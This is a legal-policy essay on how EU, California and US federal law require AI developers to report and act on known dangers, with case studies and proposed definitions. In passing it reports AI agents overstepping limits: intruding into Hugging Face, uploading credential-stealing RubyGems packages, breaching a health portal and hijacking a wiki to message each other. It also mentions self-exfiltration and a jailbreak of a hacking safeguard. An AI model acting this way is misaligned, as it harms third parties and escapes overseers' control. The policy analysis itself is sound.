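Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers frontier models, which the Act calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Their developers must test them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The duty to mitigate is the most important of these when a danger is discovered before it causes harm. A developer that knew its model helped novices work with a pathogen, and did nothing for two months, would struggle to argue that it was mitigating the risk.

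The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, makes this duty more specific. A signatory must decide in advance which systemic risks it will accept. If a risk is unacceptable, the signatory must take appropriate measures before going further, such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it. It must also update its safety report to the European AI Office if it has reason to believe that its reasons for accepting a risk no longer hold. In the pathogen case, the March results would very likely have required this update.

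The AI Office can demand further mitigation or require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

Article 55 still falls short of a clear duty to act on a known danger. It sets no deadline for mitigation, so a developer can argue that it was still studying its options. A developer that has not signed the Code can also dispute how much mitigation the article requires.

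### The definition of a serious incident and the RubyGems case

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires a report "without undue delay" on serious incidents and "possible corrective measures to address them" (reproduced in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). This duty is weaker than the wording suggests. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the duty depends on the definition of a serious incident, and that this definition does not fit AI models.

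The problem arose because legislators first drafted the Act for AI systems with a particular purpose and added the rules on models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They applied the existing definition of a serious incident, with its four outcomes, to the new rules without adapting it. The institute tests the definition on the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Nobody died, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and there is no public sign of a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. The remaining outcome is harm to property, which here seems to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, OpenAI therefore did not have to report the intrusion, one of the most prominent AI incidents of the year.

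However, OpenAI did report it to the AI Office. The European Commission's guidelines interpret the term more widely, to include "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to a model or its physical infrastructure. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, contains similar wording. The guidelines give "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment, as one example. The institute infers from this that a breach can count whether the model is the attacker or the target.

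The institute makes a good argument for the wider reading. EU courts interpret a law in light of its purpose, and the purpose here is to tell regulators about risks that only developers can see. But the guidelines and the Code do not bind courts, and a judge who generally accepts purposive readings may still hesitate to fine a company for failing to report an event that the Act's definition leaves out. The drafters could have avoided this problem by writing a separate definition for models.

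An earlier incident suggests that a company may not report a danger when its duty to do so is uncertain. In May 2026, OpenAI agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, the public registry from which programmers download packages of Ruby code. Some of the uploaded packages tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. It has not said whether it reported another incident, a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

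The Institute for Law & AI suggests that legal uncertainty may be at least part of the reason OpenAI did not report to the regulator that agents were trying to steal credentials from strangers. That is plausible, since stealing passwords is no more physical than misusing Hugging Face's servers remotely, but the lack of a report does not prove it. The company may have thought the incident was too minor or that the models involved were outside the Act. The Act clearly applies to models on the EU market, but it is less certain whether it applies to a model that a company uses only internally.

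Companies can also report incidents too late. OpenAI has filed a report about a dormant German wiki that its agents took over in the spring of 2026 and used to message each other, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, would not say when the report arrived, so it is unclear whether OpenAI met the requirement to report without undue delay. Regnier did say that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take. If the AI Office insists on this, companies that report an incident will at least have to write down how they plan to respond.

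In all three cases, something had happened outside the company. The pathogen results only show a danger, and the literal definition plainly excludes them. The institute would require reports of near misses that indicate a material increase in systemic risk, and reports of material increases in other risks, including biological ones. It thinks the present text may already allow this interpretation. Amended guidelines would help, but they would have the same weakness in court as the current ones.

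The institute also proposes to reward companies for reporting. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, much like a report under the US product safety law. A stronger version would protect the company from sanctions, as aviation law does for some reports. For a rule about known dangers, that protection should cover only the report, so a developer that reported the pathogen results in March but left the model unchanged until May should still be penalized for the two-month delay.

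### California's 2026 bills and proposals

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills about AI audits. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organizations to verify AI, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). AB 1405 requires the state to set up a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and bars unregistered auditors from carrying out certain audits from that date. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared California would have a separate system while national and international standards were still developing.

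Neither bill requires a developer to respond to a danger. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows that SB 813 adds a new chapter to the Government Code, so it leaves the duties in SB 53 as they were. Newsom signed more AI bills on September 30, mostly on employment, health care and deepfakes. One of them requires companies that make synthetic genes to verify who their customers are and check what genetic material they send out, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). In the pathogen case, these checks could stop someone from using the model's advice, but the law requires nothing of the model's developer.

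The larger changes are still proposals. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new AI safety plans after alarm over rogue AI incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. That bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. On November 18, the state published its recommendations, which it had prepared with advice from four outside experts. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main ones:

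- baseline safety standards set by the state instead of by the companies
- compulsory independent testing through training, development and release
- wider reporting of safety incidents
- shutdown protocols that independent reviewers have verified, and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors

Like any official order, a shutdown order is useful only if the state knows about the danger, so its value depends on how the legislature words the wider reporting duty.

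The Institute for Law & AI's first priority is to replace California's harm-based definition of a reportable incident with observable events, such as a model escaping its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own. Developers would have to report these events whether or not anyone was hurt. The institute prefers such events because a developer can recognize them without deciding whether they show "materially increased catastrophic risk". It also suggests requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting by failing to look.

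That would cover the RubyGems incident but not the pathogen results, since a test result is not an event of this kind. Under another of the institute's proposals, which does cover such results, large developers would report every quarter on each category of catastrophic risk, including any finding that a model has reached a capability that could pose one. They would also have to send an update within 24 hours if a risk substantially exceeded the level they had last reported. The developer in the pathogen case would then have had to tell the state almost at once. The state could investigate, but the proposal would not require the developer to restrict the model.

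The institute also recommends that the reporting duty apply to the developer, not to each frontier model. As training becomes more efficient, a model below SB 53's computing threshold may be as dangerous as one above it, and a developer would have no duty to report an incident involving it.

### Federal law and the talks in Congress

The United States has no federal law aimed specifically at frontier model developers. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad duty to disclose dangerous behavior or alarming new capabilities before they cause concrete harm. Some general laws apply in narrower cases. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. The Federal Trade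 Commission can pursue a company that conceals known dangers or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards.

None of these would require the developer in the pathogen case to say or do anything. It had no data breach, and its silence did not mislead anyone unless it had made public claims about the model's safety.

One bill proposed in Congress would require companies to report dangerous behavior by their models, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", according to Merken and Scarcella. The bill would create a duty to report before harm occurs, which the state laws mostly lack. But a definition built around models that misbehave could miss a model that helps a user with a pathogen, because that model is doing what the user asked. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have proposed a separate House bill, the FRONTIER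 Act.

The Senate talks went further. In September 2026, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a "duty of care" for the developers of the most advanced models. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that companies would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. Three days later, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) described a version in which the commerce secretary could also request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send in auditors to test its products.

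With these powers, the government could enforce the duty even if no injured person sued. But the negotiators had not settled what would count as "reasonable", and a power to block releases would not help if testers found a danger two months after the release. Although the headline referred to mitigating "known" risks, Rozen's sources described only a general duty of care, not a separate duty to act on those risks.

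Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, emphasized testing more. She wanted the national laboratories to assess whether the most powerful models could enable sophisticated cyberattacks or help people develop biological or nuclear weapons. Such tests would give the government the evidence that a duty to act needs, so a company could not keep it to itself. But a law would still have to require someone to respond to a bad result.

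Part of the measure under discussion would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models, including weapons of mass destruction. If Congress adopted a vague duty of care and displaced SB 53 in return, the government might gain the power to ask questions but lose the incident reports it needs to know what to ask. A federal law should leave state reporting duties in place until it has equivalent ones. SB 53 already offers a model, since it lets a developer comply by following a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict.

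The measure was unlikely to pass even before the November elections. President Donald Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate. Bloomberg reported that in November he told foreign leaders the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". On November 18, Newsom was still criticizing the federal government for not creating any meaningful oversight of AI.

### Who must report and who must act

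The table shows what each set of laws requires and what it leaves out, for a company that knows of a serious danger.

| Law | Who must report | Who must act | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers, within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Large developers, as far as their own frameworks promise | Most dangers found before harm; deployers; penalties for smaller developers |
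| New York, RAISE Act as amended (enforcement from January 1, 2027) | Covered developers, within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | Covered developers, as far as their own frameworks promise | Most dangers found before harm; deployers |
| Illinois (reports from 2027, frameworks and audits from 2028) | Frontier developers, within 72 hours of a reasonable belief, or 24 hours if the risk is imminent | Large developers, as far as their own frameworks promise, with a yearly audit | Most dangers found before harm; deployers; any check on whether the framework is adequate |
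| EU AI Act, frontier models (enforceable since August 2, 2026) | Developers, without undue delay after a serious incident | Developers, who must mitigate systemic risks | A deadline for mitigation; a clear duty to report dangers before harm; possibly internal models |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028) | Developers and deployers, once they are aware of a risk or have reason to consider that there may be one | Developers must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the Act; deployers must suspend use of one that may present a risk | General-purpose models outside the high-risk uses |
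| US federal law | Public companies, for cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors | Nobody, under any law specific to frontier models | Nearly all dangers found before harm |

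## Defining the danger

Most of the gaps in the AI laws concern dangers that a company finds before anyone is hurt. To close them, a drafter has to define a danger that hasn't yet harmed anyone, which is the hardest part of the rule to write. If the definition is too narrow, the company with the pathogen results could lawfully ignore them, but if it is too broad, a company might have to restrict its model whenever someone described a hypothetical disaster.

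### "Substantial and specific danger" in court

In 1978, Congress put the phrase "substantial and specific danger" into the law protecting federal employees, and the Senate committee report explained it with two examples. The law does not protect an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complains in general terms that the agency is failing to protect the environment, but it does protect a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who reports that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate. The engineer can report the danger before an accident happens, but has to identify what could fail.

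The leading case is *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010). Teresa Chambers was chief of the US Park Police, which patrols national parkland around Washington, D.C. In December 2003, the Washington Post published her warning that the force had too few officers. The Baltimore–Washington Parkway often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four because more were guarding the monuments, and traffic accidents there had increased. The department fired her in 2004. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears such cases, held that the law protected her warning about the parkway, and she got her job back in 2011.

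The court considered three factors:

- how likely the harm is, since a danger that could cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions does not qualify
- how soon the harm may occur, with the near future counting for more than the distant future
- how grave the consequences would be

Likelihood and timing help determine whether the danger is specific, and gravity helps determine whether it is substantial. The court gave no formula for weighing these factors against each other.

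Chambers could point to a particular road and to accidents that were already happening. In *Herman v. Department of Justice* (1999), a psychologist at a federal prison camp complained about its arrangements for watching suicidal inmates, and the Federal Circuit thought the danger too speculative. Suicide is a real risk in prison, but he had little evidence that these arrangements had failed or were about to. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears these disputes before the court does, has likewise refused to protect warnings about remote or ill-defined dangers that involve no particular person, place or thing.

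A danger may also depend on somebody else committing a crime. In 2003, the Transportation Security Administration warned its air marshals of a possible hijacking plot, then soon canceled missions that required overnight stays, to save on hotel costs. Robert MacLean, one of the marshals, told a reporter about the cancellations. His case reached the Supreme Court in 2015 on a different question, but a Federal Circuit judge had already written that the conduct he alleged, if proven, was "at the core" of the whistleblower statute, even though no hijacking had followed the warning.

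### The pathogen results under the three factors

The developer's best argument is that an outbreak is unlikely. For the model to cause one, somebody must want to cause an outbreak, obtain a pathogen and a laboratory, choose this model, and then succeed at all the steps the tests did not cover. The developer could estimate a probability for each of these and multiply them to get a very small number.

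The danger is not speculative in the sense of *Herman*, though the number may well be small. The testers measured what people with modest training could do with and without the model, so they have evidence for the one step in the chain that the developer controls. They can identify the model, the function, the users it helps and the kind of harm. Their report resembles the engineer's warning about the cooling system more than the general complaint about the environment.

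Timing is more difficult because an attack could come in three months, in ten years or never. But the opportunity for an attack exists from the day the model is available, just as a reactor with a bad cooling system is dangerous before anyone knows when it will overheat. The statutory test should therefore be how soon the harm *could* occur. The developer cannot dispute the gravity of the harm, which could be a pandemic.

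A court that followed *Chambers* would probably find a substantial and specific danger here. But a judge who gave most weight to timing might well disagree, and the developer would have good reason to litigate the point. A drafter can prevent much of that dispute by stating how the factors relate.

### Six kinds of trigger

An open standard with factors is only one way to define the danger. The table compares it with five others.

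| Trigger | A real danger it can miss | A minor danger it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Open standard with factors | One whose likelihood the company disputes for months | A remote scenario that an alarmed official describes vividly |
| List of risk types | A chatbot that encourages suicide, if the list covers only weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | A cyberattack that defaces one small website |
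| Casualty or damage threshold | Near-certain deaths just below the number | A far-fetched scenario with a large enough death toll |
| Observed event | The pathogen results, because nobody has misused the model | A model that leaves its test environment by accident and does nothing outside it |
| Test result | A capability that nobody tested | A high score on questions that any textbook answers |
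| Regulator's finding | Anything the regulator has not heard about | A weakness that officials misjudge or single out for political reasons |

Events are the easiest trigger to prove, so they suit the reporting duty that the Institute for Law & AI proposes. But for a biological danger, the first event may be the outbreak itself, and a duty triggered then would come too late to prevent it.

Test results come earlier, but their value depends on the test. A model that answers virology questions well may provide nothing that a student couldn't find in a library. The pathogen tests were more informative because they compared people with and without the model. Tests can also understate a danger, since a tester who prompts the model poorly may miss an ability that a determined user would find. A statute that named a specific test would soon be out of date, and developers could train their models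 to do badly on it.

The best definition probably combines an open standard, to cover dangers nobody foresaw, with a short list of findings that always qualify, as smallpox does in Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations. The list could include a finding that a model gives novices material help with a dangerous pathogen beyond what published sources offer. A company that made this finding could not then delay its response by debating the likelihood of an attack.

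### California's definition of catastrophic risk

SB 53 combines a list with a threshold. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

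- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes lawful federal government activity, harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, and information that anyone can find in substantially similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model.

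Because the harm must come from a single incident, a model whose bad medical advice killed 200 people one at a time would not qualify. The cyberattack branch covers a model that attacks on its own, so an attack on a hospital in which a criminal closely directs the model may fall outside it, whatever the damage. The act never defines "material", so it is unclear whether a 1 percent chance is enough.

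The exclusion for public information is well drafted because it lets a developer cite a textbook in its defense but not a competitor's model. Otherwise, two companies with equally dangerous models could each cite the other's, and neither would have to act. The exclusion does not apply to the pathogen results because the testers found that published sources did not offer the same help.

SB 53 uses the definition mainly to determine what a company must assess, publish and report, and which employees it may not punish. Misclassifying a borderline case does limited damage for those purposes, but it matters much more if the same definition determines when someone may stop a dangerous model.

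### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Anthropic's federal proposals borrow California's definition for that purpose. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, recommended that governments be able to block or deter the release of unsafe models. It listed four categories of risk: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate any of these. Under one of its options, an agency could act if a company's risk assessment or an independent evaluation found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" in one of the categories, even with the model's safeguards in place. The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

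The framework also included options for restraining the agency, such as requiring it to go to court for every remedy or denying it the power to act on its own assessment of risk. If a catastrophe was imminent, the agency could get a provisional remedy or a faster hearing.

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. An independent evaluator who found such a risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing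 the assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, and no other federal agency or official could suspend it.

The October draft is narrower than the June framework. It allows a model to be blocked only if the danger is imminent, whereas in the framework imminence was a reason to act faster.

#### The company's case

An Anthropic spokesperson described the draft's contents as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, gave a fuller defense. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes it and answers it point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino argued that the government could abuse the substantial power to stop a model,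 so a court should apply a meaningful standard. He said the court should still be able to act quickly in an emergency, as courts already can over urgent workplace and chemical dangers. He also said that the thresholds came directly from California law and that the draft would leave the government's other tools intact, including export controls and other national security powers.

That last point is hard to reconcile with the reported ban on suspension by any other agency. If Congress wants to preserve export controls, it should say so in the text.

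#### The critics' case

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. It would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

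The evaluators are another weak point. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft doesn't require them to be licensed, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. An evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason not to find an imminent risk.

Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, rejects the comparison with workplace and chemical dangers because a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo. He thinks the government should be able to take the model down first and argue about it afterward, under a formal procedure that lets the company quickly challenge the decision.

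The numbers match California's, as Cimino says, but California does not require the risk to be imminent or use the numbers to decide whether anyone may stop a model. Calvin's objection is the easiest to meet, because a few extra words would require the court to weigh both harms. According to Hashim, the draft would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. That makes a narrow definition more dangerous, because nobody else could act on a risk it missed.

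After several days of criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the parts of its draft bill that would override state law and admitted that their wording was "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). It made no similar promise about the definition of the danger. Cimino said only that it was probably time to re-evaluate the thresholds and that he welcomed further discussion of the court's standard.

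### Two dangers in numbers

Suppose a developer's experts estimate a 0.5 percent chance each year that someone will use its model to cause an outbreak that kills 20,000 people, or 100 expected deaths a year. The risk is foreseeable, comes from a listed cause and far exceeds 50 deaths. But it is not imminent in any ordinary sense, because the chance of an attack in the next month is about 1 in 2,400. Under the draft's terms, the government probably could not block the model in any month while the estimate stayed the same, even though the chance of an attack over ten years would be almost 5 percent.

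Suppose that a different model is almost certain to enable a cyberattack on a hospital network next week, and that the attack would kill 40 people, seriously injure nobody else and cause $200 million in damage. This danger is imminent, but it falls outside the draft because 40 is less than 50. If the attack also seriously injured 11 people, the total would be 51 and the government could go to court.

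A threshold of expected deaths would catch both dangers. If the law set it at 25, the model that might cause an outbreak would exceed it with 100 a year, and the one that threatened the hospitals with almost 40. However, the estimate of 0.5 percent is very uncertain, and equally careful experts might say 0.05 percent or 5 percent, which would mean 10 expected deaths a year or 1,000. A company that had to act above 25 would be tempted to hire the expert with the lowest estimate. Expected deaths are therefore a poor trigger for a legal duty, though they are useful for checking a decision.

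Delay increases the expected number of deaths. Under the 0.5 percent estimate, two months of inaction, as in the pathogen case, would mean about 17 expected deaths. Two weeks spent waiting for a judge would mean about four, which might be acceptable in exchange for a check on the government's power. In the hospital case, two weeks would be too long to save anyone. Imminence should therefore affect how quickly a company must act, but not whether it must act.

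A definition along these lines would cover both cases:

> A danger is substantial and specific if credible evidence shows a plausible route from an identified capability, behavior or weakness of a model to death, serious injury or comparable harm. In deciding whether the danger is substantial, the agency and the courts must consider together how grave the harm would be, how likely it is and how soon it could occur. The graver the harm, the less likely it needs to be. A danger may qualify even if nobody has been harmed, the harm depends on another person's wrongdoing, or nobody can predict when it will occur. A finding on the agency's published list always qualifies.

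The outbreak qualifies because it would be so severe, and the attack on the hospitals qualifies because it is so likely. A vague fear that a model might someday help a terrorist does not qualify, because there is no evidence of a specific capability or of how it would lead to harm. The term "comparable harm" is deliberately open-ended, and the agency would need to explain whether it includes, for example, a city losing its water supply for a week.

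Under this definition, a company could not win the argument merely by showing that nobody can predict when the harm would occur. Hard cases would remain, because the definition would not settle disputes between experts whose probability estimates differ by a factor of 100.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about whether a known weakness was a serious danger. On June 9, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a limited group. Fable 5 had safeguards against misuse for hacking. Testers at Amazon found a "jailbreak", a way around these safeguards, and the government learned of it.

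On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a company needs an export license for something it could previously do without one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a license before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

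Anthropic denied that the weakness was serious. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. It said it had seen a demonstration of the technique uncovering a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities, and had found that other public models could discover them without a jailbreak. It also said that no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of the model's hacking abilities.

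Administration officials described a much larger problem in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying the workaround opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" and said the company had not taken requests to fix the problem seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had called without details and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that it had never refused to fix anything.

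Anthropic judged the weakness by what the testers had done with it, while the officials judged it by what an attacker might do. The seriousness of a broken safeguard depends on what it was protecting, so the law has to take that into account. The agency would need evidence of how much of the model's hacking ability the technique unlocked, how reliably it worked, and what that ability added to the tools attackers already had.

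The company's comparison with other public models is relevant to the last point but should not settle the matter. It would not qualify for California's exclusion, and rightly, because every developer could make the same argument. If other models can find the same few bugs, the demonstration was unimpressive, but that leaves open what else the jailbreak could have unlocked.

Based on the public evidence, the danger was specific, because officials could identify a model, a technique and a type of misuse, but nobody has published evidence that it was substantial. The order was easy to justify if the officials described the danger accurately. If the company's description was accurate, the government took a widely used model off the market over a handful of known bugs.

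The government lifted the controls on June 30, and both models returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026), the company had added a classifier, a program that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique "in over 99% of cases". This is good evidence that the company could reduce the danger within weeks, but it doesn't show how serious the danger had been. A 99 percent block rate also leaves some danger. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, though in practice the company might notice and block the account first.

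The order had a weak legal basis for a dispute of this kind. The government never published it, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. That act lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a license for activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. If that was the basis, the two sides were arguing about a different question from the legal one. The secrecy also encouraged speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had labeled a supply chain risk in February.

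Hashim believes the October draft was Anthropic's attempt to protect itself after this treatment, which would explain the draft's high bar and its ban on suspension by other agencies. But a clear definition of the danger and published reasons would have protected Anthropic from an arbitrary order just as well, without making a dangerous model so hard to stop.

### Fair notice

A company could object that "substantial and specific danger" is too vague to support a penalty. Under the US Constitution, a law that punishes people must be clear enough for them to know what it prohibits and must not let officials enforce it as they please. Courts rejected vagueness objections from SeaWorld and Spectrum, but they were applying older statutes, and a new AI law would face the objection again.

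The Supreme Court tolerates more vagueness in some laws than in others. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), it upheld a local ordinance that required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. It said that business regulations can be less precise because companies can study the law in advance and ask the authorities what it means. Laws with civil penalties can also be less precise than those with criminal penalties. Requiring that the company knew what it was doing also makes a vague law easier to uphold, since this protects people who break a rule by accident.

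*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is even more useful to a drafter. The Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes involving a "serious potential risk of physical injury", mainly because judges had to ignore what the defendant had done, imagine the ordinary version of the crime and estimate how risky that would be. The Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real-world conduct.

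A developer might cite *Johnson* to argue that an AI law makes judges imagine an ordinary terrorist and guess what that person would do with the model. Drafters can answer this argument by tying the law's trigger to evidence about the actual model, as the definition above does. The pathogen results are facts, and so is the company's decision to leave the model unchanged. A judge would still have to predict how people might misuse the model, but would base that prediction on a measured ability.

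A drafter should be more careful with criminal penalties. It would be safer to limit them to findings on the published list, or to cases where the company itself had concluded that the danger was serious. A prosecutor could then prove what the company believed without asking a jury to settle a scientific dispute.

Guidance can supply much of the missing detail. The agency could publish worked examples, such as a test result that requires action and one that does not, and explain the difference. Just Security recommends that Commerce do something similar for the Fable 5 order by describing the threat, the steps that would cure it, and the likelihood that other models have the same weakness. Some of the technical detail would have to stay confidential, because a full account of a jailbreak would teach people to use it. Anthropic's draft would make such guidance harder to produce because, in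 Hashim's reading, it would never let the department set standards for what counts as a safe model.

However, an agency cannot use new guidance to punish past conduct. In *General Electric Co. v. EPA* (1995), the D.C. Circuit accepted the agency's interpretation of its rules on toxic chemical disposal, but canceled a $25,000 fine because the company could not have known of that interpretation beforehand. Similarly, an agency could order a developer to fix an unfamiliar AI danger at once, but penalize only developers that had fair warning.

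A company that still has doubts could ask for a ruling in advance. The US law against bribing foreign officials has a procedure for this. A company describes a planned transaction, and the Justice Department has 30 days after receiving a complete request to say whether it would bring a case. A favorable answer creates a presumption that the transaction is lawful, which prosecutors can rebut. Companies have seldom used the procedure, partly because few want to tell a prosecutor about their problems.

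An AI version would need a shorter deadline and a promise that asking for a ruling is not an admission. The developer would submit its test results and proposed response, and the agency would decide whether the danger qualifies. The ruling should cover only the facts submitted, so that it lapses if a new version of the model is more capable or new test results are worse. The developer should also have to keep the dangerous function restricted until the agency rules. Otherwise, the company with the pathogen results could have asked for a ruling in March and left the model running while it waited.

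## Who must act and what counts as knowing

The redrafted clause put the duty to act on the developer alone. That is enough in the pathogen case, where one company trained, tested and ran the model. But many models pass through several companies before they reach the public, and each company knows different things about them.

### From developer to host to deployer

Suppose the developer in the pathogen case also lets a cloud company sell access to the model from its own data centers. A software company buys that access and builds a laboratory assistant for biology students. A novice could now get the same dangerous help from any of the three companies.

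The developer knows the most about the model itself and can retrain or withdraw it. A model bill written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, calls the developer's access to test results and control mechanisms "functionally exclusive" (Tsalidis, in *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*). But the developer may not see the conversations on the cloud company's servers, so it could miss signs that somebody is misusing the model.

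What the cloud host knows and can do depends on what it sells. If it only rents out computers, it may not know which models its customers run. If it sells access to the model, it can block requests, cut off a customer or stop offering the model. It can't retrain the model, though, and it hasn't seen the test results unless the developer shared them.

The deployer sees how students use the assistant, so it might be the first to notice that one of them has gotten past a filter. It can switch the assistant off, but the model would still be available everywhere else. Many deployers also don't monitor their systems. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on evaluating frontier models, cites figures showing that fewer than half of organizations, and only 9 percent of small firms, monitor the AI systems they run for accuracy, drift and misuse.

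AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, make it even harder to say who knew what. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user gave a lawful instruction, and the developer can say that it built a general-purpose tool. Mukherjee and Chang propose mapping how the people and systems interacted so that a court could divide the blame among developers, deployers and users. That would help a judge after the harm, but a law that imposes a duty to act has to identify the responsible company beforehand.

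### Knowledge or control

A legislature could impose the duty on everyone who knows of the danger, or only on whoever has control over it.

A duty on everyone who knows of a danger would cover the company that notices it first, as it did when a customer reported the salmonella in Basic Food Flavors' product. Nobody could keep quiet by assuming the problem was somebody else's. But a company that knows about a danger may be unable to fix it. A deployer that learned of the pathogen results could not repair the model, so penalizing it for failing to would be pointless.

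A duty based on control avoids that problem. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, takes this approach to AI assistants, arguing that their developers owe users fiduciary duties, the strict duties that a trustee owes to a beneficiary. Under his theory, if one company trains the assistant and another monitors and revises it, each owes the duties that go with what it controls, and if they share control, they share the duties. The theory protects users, so it would not help strangers threatened by a pathogen, but the same way of dividing duties would work for them too. However, if the duty depends on control alone, it may fall on the company that learns of the danger last.

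It is better to separate the duty to report from the duty to act. Every company in the supply chain that learns of the danger should have to report it and then take whatever corrective action is within its power. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems already come close to this, since a deployer must report a risk and suspend its use of the system but does not have to repair it.

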